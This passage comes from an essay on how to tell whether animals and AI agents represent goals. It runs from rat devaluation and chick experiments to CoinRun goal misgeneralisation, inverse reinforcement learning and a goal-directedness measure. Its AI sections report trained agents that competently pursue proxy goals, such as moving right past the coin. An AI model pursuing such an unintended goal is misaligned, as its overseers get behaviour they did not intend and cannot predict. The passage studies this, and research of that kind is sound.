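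The criterion also excludes systems that pursue an end without a plan. An acoustic torpedo steers by the sound it is receiving now. Even if it keeps a preset target frequency throughout the run, that setting does not arrange different acts in a sequence. The minimax program for noughts and crosses is a harder case because it copes at once with reversed rules. But it works out each move afresh and keeps nothing from the last search, so it has no standing plan.

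So a system can have a standing plan without a goal of its own, and can pursue an end without a standing plan. Finding a standing plan still helps an observer predict which changes a system will ignore and when it will notice them. In a trained neural network, researchers can also look for the plan inside and alter it directly, which nobody can yet do with a wasp. But finding the wasp's plan does not settle what it is for. She kept bringing caterpillars to a nest with no larva in it while Baerends removed them one by one. A standing plan would lead us to expect this, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that she made each of those trips in order to feed a larva.

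## The rat at the lever: testing whether an animal represents its goal

People who say that a rat presses a lever to get food usually mean that the rat wants the food and believes that pressing is a way to get it. Both claims could be false. A rat that pressed merely out of habit would behave the same way as long as it was hungry and pressing produced food, just as Baerends's wasp kept bringing caterpillars to a nest he had emptied.

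Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, defend a criterion they had proposed five years earlier. They would explain an animal's act by a belief and a desire only if experiments show that the act depends on the belief that it causes access to some outcome and on the desire for that outcome. The two must also combine rationally, so that the animal does what would satisfy the desire if the belief were true. An experimenter can test this by changing how much the animal wants the outcome, or whether the act produces it, and seeing whether the behaviour changes accordingly.

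### Chicks that chased their food away

Walking up to food looks like a simple case of acting on such a belief. *An approach through the looking-glass* (Hershberger, 1986) tested this with 40 hungry young chicks in a narrow runway containing a food cup they had already eaten from. Photocells tracked each chick, and a motor moved the cup in the same direction as the chick. For 20 chicks, the cup moved twice as far as they did. If a chick walked 10 centimetres towards the cup, the gap grew by 10 centimetres, and if it walked 10 centimetres away, the gap shrank by the same amount. These chicks could reach the food only by walking away from it. For the other 20, the cup moved half as far as they did, so they could reach it by walking towards it, but had to walk twice the usual distance.

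Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute to reach the cup on each trial. For half of each group, the walls moved with the cup; for the other half, only the cup moved. The chicks that had to walk further succeeded on 94 per cent of trials with moving walls and 99 per cent without. Those that had to walk away from the cup succeeded on 22 per cent with moving walls and 35 per cent without. Five of the ten chicks with the retreating cup and moving walls never got beyond the easiest starting position, 7.6 centimetres from the food. When Hershberger switched the machinery off at the end, every group reached the cup on at least 96 per cent of trials, so the chicks were hungry enough and could walk well enough.

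Heyes and Dickinson used this experiment to argue that approach is poor evidence of an instrumental belief. If the chicks had walked towards the cup because they believed this would get them food, a hundred trials in which walking towards it drove the food away should have changed that belief.

Hershberger concluded instead that a chick intends to see the cup loom larger, and that its muscles automatically reduce the difference between this intended view and what it sees. Reversing the effect of its movements makes the same mechanism increase the difference. On this account, the chick has an aim but can't choose the movements that achieve it. The two readings are compatible, because a chick may want the food without knowing how to get it.

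One chick did find a way to reach the food. It stood tall, facing the wall, and sidestepped until a piece of glitter tape fixed above the cup was straight in front of it. Then it lowered its head and ate. It failed on only 6 of its last 60 trials. If it lowered its head too soon or too late, it chased the cup away like the others, but it soon stopped and went back to sidestepping. This looks much more like choosing a means to an end, but we can infer little from one chick's solution about why chicks ordinarily walk towards food.

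### Spoiling the food

A lever press is a better test case, because the experimenter decides what it brings. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats with two kinds of food and then spoiled one of them. The experiment had three steps:

1. The rats earned one food by pressing a lever and received the other without having to do anything for it.
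2. The experimenters gave one group an aversion to the food it had earned, and the other group an aversion to the free food.
3. Both groups could press the lever again, but no food of either kind arrived.

The rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed the lever less. Both groups had acquired an aversion to something they used to eat, so a general loss of appetite can't explain the difference. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The lever produced nothing during the test, so the rats couldn't have learned from pressing it that it now led to something unpleasant. They had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing brought this food and that this food was now bad.

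The speed of the change also matters. According to *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, the hallmark of the test is that the animal refrains the first time it could act, since a decline over many attempts might be new learning. Adams and Dickinson's result is weaker, because their rats pressed the lever less but did not necessarily stop.

Later experiments complicated the idea that a rat's desire for a food changes as soon as it falls ill after eating it. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe rats that pressed a lever for sugar solution and were then made ill with an injection of lithium chloride. A single illness reduced their pressing only if they had tasted the sugar again before the test. Robert Rescorla, however, found a reduction in other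 experiments even when rats had not tasted the food again.

Balleine and colleagues thought the difference depended on how close the act was to the food. They trained 16 thirsty rats to press a lever and then pull a chain, or the reverse, for sugar solution. Half received the injection that made them ill straight after their session with sugar, and the other half received it six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the sugar. The rats injected immediately later performed the second act less, but not the first. In a second experiment, the first act also declined once the rats had tasted the sugar again. The researchers attribute the change in the second act to Pavlovian learning, in which an animal learns that one event signals another regardless of what it does.

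A rat that keeps pressing the lever after the food is devalued may represent the food but not yet know that it dislikes that food. A response made right next to the food may weaken after devaluation even if it doesn't depend on a belief that the response produces the food.

### Food that comes anyway

A matching test changes the effect of pressing but leaves the food as attractive as before. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes the usual procedure, called contingency degradation. After an animal has learned to press a lever for food, the experimenter delivers the same food whether or not it presses, and the animal presses less.

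What matters here is the difference that the act makes:

Δ*P* = *P*(food | press) − *P*(food | no press).

Suppose one press in twenty produces a pellet, and no pellets arrive without a press. Then Δ*P* is 0.05. If the experimenter also delivers a pellet in one of every twenty seconds without a press, Δ*P* falls to zero, although a press is followed by food as often as before. A rat that had only learned to connect pressing with food would have no reason to stop.

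Free pellets might also reduce pressing by keeping the rat busy at the food tray. Experimenters can check this by training a rat to perform two acts, each for a different food, and then giving away only one of the foods, since distraction alone should affect both acts. *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat* used this kind of procedure with rats that had learned to press a lever and push a tilting device. The same rats had already taken a devaluation test, so the experiment could examine the two parts of the criterion separately in each animal.

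### When the same press becomes a habit

Christopher Adams, who had run the 1981 experiment with Dickinson, soon found that devaluing the food no longer reduces lever pressing if training goes on long enough. Rats pressed less after devaluation if they had been trained with 100 rewarded presses, but not if they had been trained with 500. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* describes many later replications in animals. Psychologists call the press a habit once it no longer depends on the present value of the food. The setup is unchanged and the press has the same function, but the represented goal no longer controls it.

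Whether a response depends on its outcome can also vary within one test. In *Stimulus control of habits*, signals indicated which of two responses would currently earn rats food. Over training as a whole, both signals and both responses had been equally associated with the food. After the food was devalued, the rats reduced the response that suited the signal, but not the other one. They seem to have learned that a particular response brings food in a particular situation, not just that the response is generally connected with food.

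Long training does not reliably produce habits in people, so the number of repetitions is a poor guide to whether someone is acting from habit. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five experiments, run between 2011 and 2016, in which participants learned simple responses that earned rewards or avoided punishments. The researchers expected more practice to make participants less sensitive to devaluation, but did not find this effect in any of the experiments.

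### Stored values and calculated values

Researchers who model learning on a computer distinguish two ways of deciding what an act is worth. A model-free agent stores one number for each act and adjusts it after each reward. A model-based agent stores what each act leads to and how good each outcome is, and calculates the value of the act when it has to choose. With *Q* as the stored value, *r* as the reward just received and α as the learning rate, the model-free agent uses the rule

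*Q*(act) ← *Q*(act) + α[*r* − *Q*(act)].

The model-based agent instead calculates

*V*(act) = Σ *P*(outcome | act) × *u*(outcome),

where *u* is the present value of an outcome and the sum runs over all the outcomes the act might have.

*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* simulates the lever experiment with food worth 1 during training and −1 after it is paired with poison. Suppose an agent can press a lever for this food or pull a chain for sugar solution, which is worth 0.5 throughout. Each act always brings its reward, the learning rate is 0.1, and the agent performs each act 30 times.

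The model-free agent's value for pressing starts at zero and rises to 1 − 0.9³⁰ = 0.96. Its value for pulling rises to half of that, 0.48. If the model-based agent learns the probability of each outcome at the same rate, it arrives at 0.96 for both, and so at the same two values, 0.96 × 1 and 0.96 × 0.5. Nobody could tell the agents apart by watching them during training. The experimenter then poisons the food away from the lever:

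| Agent | Value of pressing | Value of pulling | First choice in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either agent, before the poisoning | 0.96 | 0.48 | Press |
| Model-free, after the poisoning | 0.96 | 0.48 | Press |
| Model-based, after the poisoning | −0.96 | 0.48 | Pull |

The model-based agent changes its behaviour at once because it uses the food's new value in its calculation. The model-free agent has kept no record of which food made pressing worth 0.96, so poisoning the food does not change that value. In a test without food, it presses seven times before the missing rewards lower the value of pressing below that of pulling. It would do the same if the food were still good. If the test delivered the poisoned food, the agent would switch after three presses, and an observer might mistake this quick learning for foresight.

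Comparing the two agents also suggests why habits form. Looking up a stored number is faster than working out consequences, and is nearly as accurate as long as the world stays the same. The behaviour of the rats that had to taste the sugar again is also consistent with this account, if tasting is what updates *u*. But the devaluation result requires only that a rat keep what pressing brings separate from how good that outcome is, not that it do arithmetic.

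The contingency test is worse at telling the agents apart. While free food is arriving, a model-free agent can learn that waiting is as rewarding as pressing, and so press less. The test shows that behaviour is sensitive to the effect of an act, but the devaluation test gives better evidence that the animal represents the outcome.

### Mealworms and crickets

Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2024), in *Goal-directed behavior in Tenebrio molitor larvae*, wrote that nobody had yet shown this kind of control in an invertebrate, and tested mealworms, the larvae of a beetle. Each larva learned to enter one branch of a Y-shaped maze to reach a slice of apple. A day later, 20 of the 27 larvae still preferred that branch, and the researchers divided these 20 into two groups of ten. In a separate dish, one group tasted lemon straight after eating apple, while the other tasted it after wheat bran.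 The larvae then returned to the maze, which no longer contained food. None of the apple-and-lemon group entered the trained branch on the first trial. All ten larvae in the other group entered it, then gradually stopped as they found no apple.

The result is striking, but the experiment was small. A pilot study found that larvae still accepted a different food after devaluation, so a general loss of appetite is an unlikely explanation. Dissegna and colleagues also argue that, because the two branches looked the same, the larvae had learned what their choice led to and were not simply drawn to a cue associated with apple. But entering the branch is a form of approach, and Hershberger's chicks show how easily approach can be mistaken for action based on a belief about its effects. To test for such a belief, an experimenter could provide apple whichever branch a larva entered, or only when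 it stayed out of the trained one.

The evidence from other insects is mainly about Pavlovian learning. *What Is Learned in Pavlovian Conditioning in Crickets?* (Mizunami, 2021) reviews experiments in which thirsty crickets smelled an odour just before they received water. After four pairings in one day, they preferred that odour to another, but lost the preference once they had drunk their fill. After four pairings a day for three days, they kept the preference even when they were no longer thirsty. Twelve pairings in one day did not have this effect, so spacing the training over several days seems to matter. Honeybees and fruit flies also respond less to an odour after researchers devalue the food or water it signals. All these insects seem to represent the reward in some way, but they did not have to do anything to get it during training, so the experiments cannot show that the insects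 have beliefs about the effects of their actions.

Bumblebees have recently shown behaviour that looks more like means-end reasoning. The University of Oulu's *Bumble bees show spontaneous problem-solving in study published in Science* reports that they solved a new problem, without training on the solution, by moving a ball to a blue flower and using it to climb up. According to the news station KEYT, they succeeded even when they could not see the flower from where the ball started, and the researcher Olli Loukola called this "true goal-directed behavior". The bees' success in a new situation is good evidence of plasticity. A devaluation test would also show whether they would leave the ball alone after learning elsewhere that the reward in blue flowers had turned bitter.

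The evidence that invertebrates represent their goals comes from a few experiments, and only one of them, the mealworm study, combines a learned choice with devaluation.

### Is the test too tied to the laboratory?

The philosopher Colin Allen and the ethologist Marc Bekoff objected in 1995 that the criterion took too little account of how animals evolved and live. They also argued that nobody can test a single belief in isolation, because a failed prediction may be due to some other assumption. The chicks, for example, still reached the food on roughly 30 per cent of trials, which might be enough for them to keep believing that approaching it works.

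Heyes and Dickinson answered the point about the chicks with the example of a pigeon. The pigeon had come to peck at a small visual signal that always preceded food. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever the bird pecked. The pecking died away, so food followed the signal again, which brought the pecking back. The bird went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. If it had pecked because it believed that pecking produced food, getting food without pecking should have weakened that belief. Instead, getting food without pecking made it start pecking again. The chicks' case is similar. They usually had to walk away from the cup before they could eat, so their successes were poor evidence that approaching it worked.

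The two sides disagreed less than it might seem about testing beliefs in isolation. Heyes and Dickinson accepted that no single experiment is decisive, and gave an example. A rat trained while hungry to press a lever for sugar solution will press differently when thirsty only if it has previously consumed both sugar solution and food pellets while thirsty. An experimenter who didn't know this, and saw no change in the pressing, would wrongly conclude that the pressing did not rest on a belief and a desire. But Heyes and Dickinson thought the greater danger was seeing purpose where there is none, since people are tempted to see it even in a sunflower turning to the light. A theory of animal beliefs must therefore specify what evidence would count against attributing them.

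Allen and Bekoff also suggested that a belief-like state might show in other ways, such as a bee's use of a map of its surroundings. Heyes and Dickinson asked how anyone could tell that the map means anything to the bee unless the bee acts rationally on what it contains. Natural selection makes even unthinking behaviour look sensible in the conditions it evolved for, so a test needs conditions where the usual connections no longer hold.

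That is a strong defence of unnatural experiments, but it does not make this criterion the definition of a represented goal. Allen (1995), in *Intentionality*, thought that defining such states before comparing many species would be a mistake, like defining gold by its colour before anyone understood atoms. Okasha finds the demand for causal knowledge too strict, because an animal might act on beliefs and desires without being able to learn new connections between acts and rewards. He would accept behaviour so flexible and complex that no other explanation is feasible. That standard covers more animals, but it depends on how good researchers are at thinking of other explanations. The *Portia* spider's detours would have met it until an experiment revealed another explanation.

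Passing the devaluation test is therefore better evidence than failing it. A rat that stops pressing for spoiled food has shown that the food's value matters to it, whereas one that carries on may be acting from habit or may not have tasted the food again. The test also works best on learned acts that bring food or drink. Baerends could alter a wasp's nest on an open heath, but it is hard to see how he could have made a well-fed larva unattractive to its mother. The same difficulty applies to Uexküll's hen, who ignored a struggling chick she could see but not hear.

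## The CoinRun agent: several goals that fit the same training behaviour

The devaluation test does not suit most trained game-playing agents. Once an agent's weights are frozen, changing the reward has no effect on it, and if the designers resumed training with a different reward, any change in behaviour would be new learning. But they can rearrange the agent's surroundings to separate a cue from its usual object, as Uexküll's experimenters did with crickets and a loudspeaker.

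In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to play a simple video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin earns 10 points and ends the level, and nothing else earns points. A program generates new levels, so memorising a few sequences of moves is not enough. The network trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, with only the screen's pixels as input. In every training level, the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall.

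Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. This was the first experimental demonstration of what is now called goal misgeneralisation, a name that the AI researcher Rohin Shah proposed. An agent misgeneralises its goal if it remains competent in new situations but seems to pursue something other than what training rewarded. They distinguish this from a failure of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or does nothing sensible, and from a badly chosen reward. The CoinRun agent was rewarded only for getting the coin, and by that measure it did poorly in the altered levels.

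The coin may have had some influence on the agent's behaviour. A player running right sometimes hits the coin by accident, so the researchers worked out how often an agent that could not see the coin would miss it. Even the agent trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed it less often than that.

Placing the coin at a random position in just 2 per cent of the training levels made agents much more likely to go for it, and a larger share made them more likely still.

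### Three candidate goals

The agent's behaviour in training fits at least three goals. They predict different behaviour only when the level changes:

| Candidate goal | Training level | Coin moved | Coin moved, end wall permeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | Runs to the far end | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
| Reach the end wall | Runs to the far end | Runs past the coin to the wall | Stops at the wall or comes back to it |
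| Move right | Runs to the far end | Runs past the coin to the wall | Runs on through the wall |
| **What the agent did** | Ran to the far end | Generally ran past the coin to the wall | Ran through the wall all 114 times it got there |

Moving the coin counts against the first goal but cannot distinguish between the other two, so Langosco and colleagues also made the end wall permeable. The agent ran through it every time it got there, so "move right" is the only one of the three candidates that still fits its behaviour.

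The network's own estimates of reward would have suggested a different answer. The training method uses two outputs of the network, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow from the situation on the screen. Training uses the critic's estimates to improve the actor. The researchers compared these estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. In a typical level with a permeable wall, the estimate peaked just before the agent reached the wall, but the agent kept running. Anyone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic's estimates would have expected it to stop there.

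"Move right" has been tested and supported only against the alternatives that somebody thought of. The agent always starts at the left, so "get away from the start" predicts the same behaviour in all three kinds of level. Starting the agent at the right-hand end, with open ground to its left, would distinguish between these two goals, but Langosco and colleagues do not report such a test.

Agents in other games behaved similarly. One that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. It continued to rely on location even when the cheese in training had varied within a small region around the corner. Another agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. It is hard to say that this agent got its goal wrong,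 because nothing in training determined whether colour or shape mattered.

In a fourth game, the agent earned rewards by opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so every key could earn a reward. When there were twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though it had no use for the extra ones. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn to pursue a substitute for the rewarded outcome, such as keys, when the substitute is easier to recognise or when the agent encounters it more often.

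### How many exceptions are enough?

A few unusual training levels may not solve the problem, although the CoinRun result might suggest that they usually will. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why. Suppose the best possible score in every level is 1, and the coin lies away from the end in 1 per cent of levels. An agent that always runs to the end, and scores nothing in those levels, still averages 0.99. Training seldom finds a perfect policy, so it may well end with this one.

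In two of the three simple maze games tested, agents trained in the standard way pursued the wrong goal until about 10 per cent of the training levels separated it from the right one. In the third, 1 per cent was enough. The 2 per cent that worked in CoinRun may therefore not be enough in other games.

One proposed remedy is to train the agent on the levels where it falls furthest short of the best it could have done, a shortfall called regret. If the agent runs past a coin it could easily have reached, its regret is high, so a second program that selects levels with high regret will keep presenting such levels. In theory, if training reduces the agent's regret to at most a small amount on every level, its average regret can't exceed that amount, however the mix of levels changes later.

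The methods tested only partly meet this ideal. When the program could calculate the best possible score exactly, the most flexible method worked in all three games, even if only one training level in 100,000 distinguished the goals. When the program had to estimate the best score from past attempts, the same method did worse than standard training in the game with keys and chests. High scores were hard to reach by chance in the unusual levels, so the estimates there were too low. The approach also needs a reward that is correct in the unusual levels, and some way of finding or making such levels. Still, there are better grounds for saying that an agent pursues the coin if it does well on levels chosen to expose its failures than if it has only met coins at the end of a level.

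### Preferences left over from earlier training

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, examined which objects agents pursue when they face choices that did not arise in training. They trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents learned one such goal, and the other 96 learned one and then a second. They then tested each agent on all 276 pairs from a set of 24 objects, using 100 mazes per pair. Some of these objects had a colour or shape that no agent had seen in training.

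The agents' choices were surprisingly orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a score *s* for each agent, and assumed that the agent would choose object A over object B with probability

*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*s*_A − *s*_B))).

If three objects score 2, 1 and 0, for instance, the agent should choose the first over the second 73 per cent of the time, and the first over the third 88 per cent of the time. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs, and the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs. The method would have failed if the agent's preferences had been circular, for example if it had preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. But consistent preferences do not show that the agent represents a goal, since a network that approached whatever looked most like its training object could also have them.

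Shape generally influenced these agents more than colour, whereas Langosco's maze agent preferred the yellow gem to the diagonal line. So whether colour or shape has more influence seems to depend on the details of the task.

Preferences from the first stage of training often persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal did not have. When both goals were red, for example, the agent came to value red more and the new shape less than when the goals shared no features. Reversing the order of two such goals could change the final preferences considerably. Someone who saw only the last stage would therefore miss information that helps predict what the agent will do elsewhere. Brown and Young predict this from the whole training history by modelling how a few numbers representing the agent's preferences change during training.

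### Many rewards for the same behaviour

In CoinRun, researchers knew the reward and wanted to find out what the agent had learned to pursue. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and tries to work out the reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced the problem in 2000, showed that behaviour in one environment generally fits infinitely many rewards, even if the agent behaves perfectly. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give their result in this form. A policy π is optimal for a reward *R* exactly when, for every action *a*,

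(*P*_π − *P*_a)(*I* − γ*P*_π)⁻¹*R* ≥ 0.

Here *R* lists the reward for each state, and *I* is the identity matrix. *P*_a contains the probabilities of moving from each state to every other if the agent takes action *a*, and *P*_π contains those probabilities if it follows its policy. The condition means that the agent could never gain by taking a different action once and then returning to its policy. If *R* is zero everywhere, the left side is zero, so the condition holds whatever the agent does. An agent that cares about nothing has no reason to prefer one action to another, so it might run right by chance.

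A simplified version of CoinRun shows how this works. Suppose the agent gets a reward *c* for touching the coin, a reward *e* for getting as far right as possible, and nothing for standing still. Ignore the time it takes to get anywhere. In training it gets both rewards at once, so running to the end is optimal if

*c* + *e* ≥ 0.

With the coin halfway along, touching it ends the level, so the agent can't both get the coin and keep going right. Running past the coin is then optimal if *e* ≥ *c* and *e* ≥ 0. A pure coin-seeker, with *c* = 1 and *e* = 0, fails the first condition. An agent with *c* = 0 and *e* = 1 satisfies both, but so does one with *c* = 1 and *e* = 2, which likes coins but likes going right more. To find out whether the agent values the coin at all, an experimenter could block the way to the right and see whether it goes for the coin. An agent with *c* = *e* = 0 would fit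 any result of this test.

Amin and Singh distinguish ambiguity about an agent's reward that further experiments can remove from ambiguity that they can't. Adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, never changes what an optimal agent does. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh think this ambiguity can be ignored. Experiments also can't rule out a reward that is the same in every state. But an experimenter who can choose how actions lead from one state to another can identify any other reward, up to adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number, with a fairly small number of well-chosen environments.

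This supports testing candidate goals by altering levels, but it depends on the strong assumption that the agent behaves optimally for the same reward in every environment the experimenter chooses. The minimax program for noughts and crosses does this when someone reverses the rules. A trained network with frozen weights applies what it learned in training to each altered level rather than working out a new optimal policy, so it may fail because it is no longer competent.

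### Bad at getting what it wants?

The CoinRun agent might want the coin but be very bad at recognising it anywhere except next to a wall. It would then have the goal its designers intended and fail because it lacks a capability. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone cannot exclude such explanations. They wrote about AI systems that try to infer people's preferences from their behaviour, but their argument applies to any policy.

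We can describe an agent by a reward *R* and a planner *p*, which turns the reward into a policy π, so that *p*(*R*) = π. The planner covers everything about how well or badly the agent pursues its reward. If the planner can be anything, any reward fits any behaviour, because some planner always turns that reward into the observed policy.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out such contrived planners. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. Any such program must contain enough information to produce the agent's policy, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy itself. But several absurd explanations are hardly any longer than that. One gives the agent no preferences and a planner that always produces the observed policy. Another gives it a reward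 for each action it actually takes and a planner that always picks the action with the highest immediate reward, which is like saying that the table for noughts and crosses wants to play exactly the moves it contains. In a third, the agent dislikes every action it takes and always chooses what it dislikes most.

Any sensible explanation can be reversed in the same way. An agent that likes going right and is good at it would behave as this one does, but so would an agent that hates going right and always acts against its own preferences. Reversing both the preference and the competence makes the program only slightly longer, so we can't choose between the two explanations by picking the simpler one.

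Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge a technical weakness in their argument, which is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. They argue only that their result holds in reasonable languages, and there is no settled definition of a reasonable language.

The result matters less for prediction than it seems, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the agent's whole policy, so all these explanations predict the same behaviour. They differ on whether the agent is succeeding. That difference matters to anyone trying to help a person get what she wants, since acting on the wrong reward could be disastrous for her. It also matters for distinguishing misgeneralised goals from failures of capability. Langosco and colleagues can say that the agent competently pursues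 the wrong goal only because they assume that an agent that dodges enemies all the way to the end is roughly competent at pursuing its goal, whatever that is. That assumption is sensible, but the agent's behaviour does not prove it.

### Predicting behaviour in new conditions

An observer usually sees only part of an agent's policy and wants to predict the rest. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how far this is possible under strong assumptions. They assume that the agent has an internal model of how its world works, knows exactly what effects its decisions have in the training environment, and always chooses what it expects to be best. They also assume that the observer knows what the agent is trying to maximise.

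Even then, an observer may be unable to predict its choices in a new environment. In one of their examples, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. The patient's blood pressure, which is at one of two levels, also affects the outcome. In training, 40 per cent of patients naturally had one of these levels. The system must then treat new patients who take another drug that fixes their blood pressure at that level. On one model of the disease, A would help 80 per cent of the new patients and B 20 per cent. On another, A would help 40 per cent and B 80 per cent. Both models exactly match everything the system observed in training, so an observer who doesn't know which one it has learned can't predict which treatment it will choose.

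Bellot and colleagues work out when an observer can exclude a decision. In this example, the smallest possible advantage of A over B, in the system's own estimation, is

*P*_A(level, success) + *P*_B(level, failure) − 1.

The first term is the share of training patients who had the relevant blood pressure and recovered if given A. The second is the share who had it and did not recover if given B. Here they are 0.4 and 0.2, which gives −0.4, so the system might still prefer B. If the relevant blood pressure had been much more common in training, with shares of 0.8 and 0.4, the result would have been 0.2, and the observer could be certain that the system would not choose B.

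If the new condition never occurred in training, both shares are zero and the result is −1, which excludes nothing. This was true of the original CoinRun agent, which had never encountered a coin away from the end of the level. The observer also can't exclude anything if the system detects a change but the observer has no information about what changed.

The observer also cannot draw a conclusion if the agent has learned to pursue a substitute for the intended outcome and the relation between the two is unknown. In the medical example, suppose the system's own measure of health registers success in at least 90 per cent of the cases where the real measure does. The smallest possible advantage of A then falls from −0.4 to −0.64. Without any such assumption, it falls to −1.

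These results mean that past behaviour cannot guarantee correct predictions in new conditions without further information, such as what causes what in the agent's world. They do not mean that such predictions will usually be wrong. A real network may also lack a consistent model of its world, and then even the guarantees that Bellot and colleagues do find would not apply.

### Goals of its own or only functions?

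The CoinRun agent might have a goal even if nobody can tell which one. On the organisational view, it has no goal, because it does nothing to maintain itself. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that some kinds of training are enough to give a system goals, while others give it only functions.

Butlin starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's view that a system acts if it has learned to respond to some feature of its surroundings by means of an internal state that correlates with that feature, as when a bird learns to eat red pellets. Butlin objects that image classifiers would then count as agents. AlexNet, a 2012 network that learned to label photographs, learned to give the label "panda" because patterns inside it correlate with pictures of pandas. But its label for one picture has no effect on which picture comes next, and its training compares each label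 separately with the correct one. The network has the function of classifying pictures, much as the heart has the function of pumping blood, and neither pursues a goal.

Reinforcement learning differs because the agent's actions affect what it encounters next. In CoinRun, training reinforces a jump that later helps the agent reach the coin. Butlin holds that a system has a goal when it has learned to produce its outputs because of what they contribute to later reward. On this view, the agent keeps its goal after its designers freeze the weights, because the same learning history still explains what it does. A second network trained to copy all the agent's actions from examples would have no goals, however well it played.

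Butlin does not discuss CoinRun, but his account clearly implies that the agent has a goal. On that account, training selected the agent's actions for their contribution to reward, and the reward came from the coin, so running past the coin would be a failure by the standard of the agent's own goal. The account is little help in predicting the agent, because someone who relied on that goal would make the wrong prediction in the altered levels. This would not trouble Butlin, because he is trying to say when standards of success apply to a system. He says explicitly that he does not mean the kind of goal that separates goal-directed behaviour from habit. Langosco and colleagues make a related comparison with evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but left them caring more about things like food and love.

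It is also unclear whether the agent's training history makes the coin its goal. Suppose the designers had rewarded the agent for reaching the place next to the end wall, and had left the coin there as decoration. Every training level would have looked the same and given the same reward at the same moment, so training could have produced the same network. If the goal is the coin in one case and the place by the wall in the other, the only difference is the designers' reward rule, which affected the network in the same way in both cases. Butlin could avoid this problem by saying that the goal in both cases is more reward, but then the coin would not be the goal in either case.

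## The simulated mouse: measuring goal-directedness with a formula

The CoinRun experiments ruled out candidate goals one at a time, but they did not measure how well a goal explains an agent's behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to measure this. In its main example, a simulated mouse starts in the middle of a small grid, with a piece of cheese to its left or right. The mouse sees where the cheese is and moves left or right.

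Following Dennett, they compare two predictions of the mouse's moves, one made by assuming that it pursues the cheese and the other by assuming that it moves at random. The mouse is goal-directed towards the cheese to the extent that the first prediction is better than the second.

### Scoring the mouse's moves

"It wants the cheese" does not yet predict anything definite, because a mouse may pursue cheese well or badly. If the observer predicted perfect behaviour, a single mistake would refute the goal. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success the mouse could have. For each level they take the most random policy that achieves it, so that the prediction assumes nothing about the mouse beyond the goal and how well it does. For a single choice, these policies have the form

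π_β(*d* | *s*) = e^(β*U*(*d*, *s*)) / Σ e^(β*U*(*d*′, *s*)),

where *s* is what the mouse sees, *d* is a move, and the sum runs over all the moves *d*′ it could make. *U*(*d*, *s*) is the utility the mouse can expect from the move, a number for how good the result is by the standard of the supposed goal. The number β sets how strongly utility governs the choice. If β is zero the policy is random, if β is large the policy nearly always picks the best move, and if β is negative it favours the worst.

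The score, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is

MEG_*U*(π) = max_β E_π[ Σₜ ( ln π_β(*d*ₜ | *s*ₜ) − ln(1/*n*) ) ].

Here π is the mouse's actual policy, E_π is the average over what that policy does, *t* counts its successive choices, and *n* is the number of moves available each time. The first logarithm measures how probable the mouse's move was under the goal hypothesis, and the second does the same for a random guess. "Max" means the observer uses whichever β predicts best. In tasks with several steps, the utility of a move must also account for the choices that follow it.

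Suppose the cheese is equally often on either side, a mouse that gets it receives a utility of 1 and a mouse that misses it −1, and this mouse moves towards the cheese 90 per cent of the time. The best β is ln 3, about 1.1, because the formula then also gives the move towards the cheese a probability of 0.9. The score is

0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 − ln 0.5 = −0.325 + 0.693 = 0.37 nats.

A nat is a unit of information, like a bit but with natural logarithms. A mouse that moves at random scores 0 nats, and one that always gets the cheese scores ln 2, or 0.69 nats. In MacDermott and colleagues' worked example, a mouse that succeeds 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19 nats.

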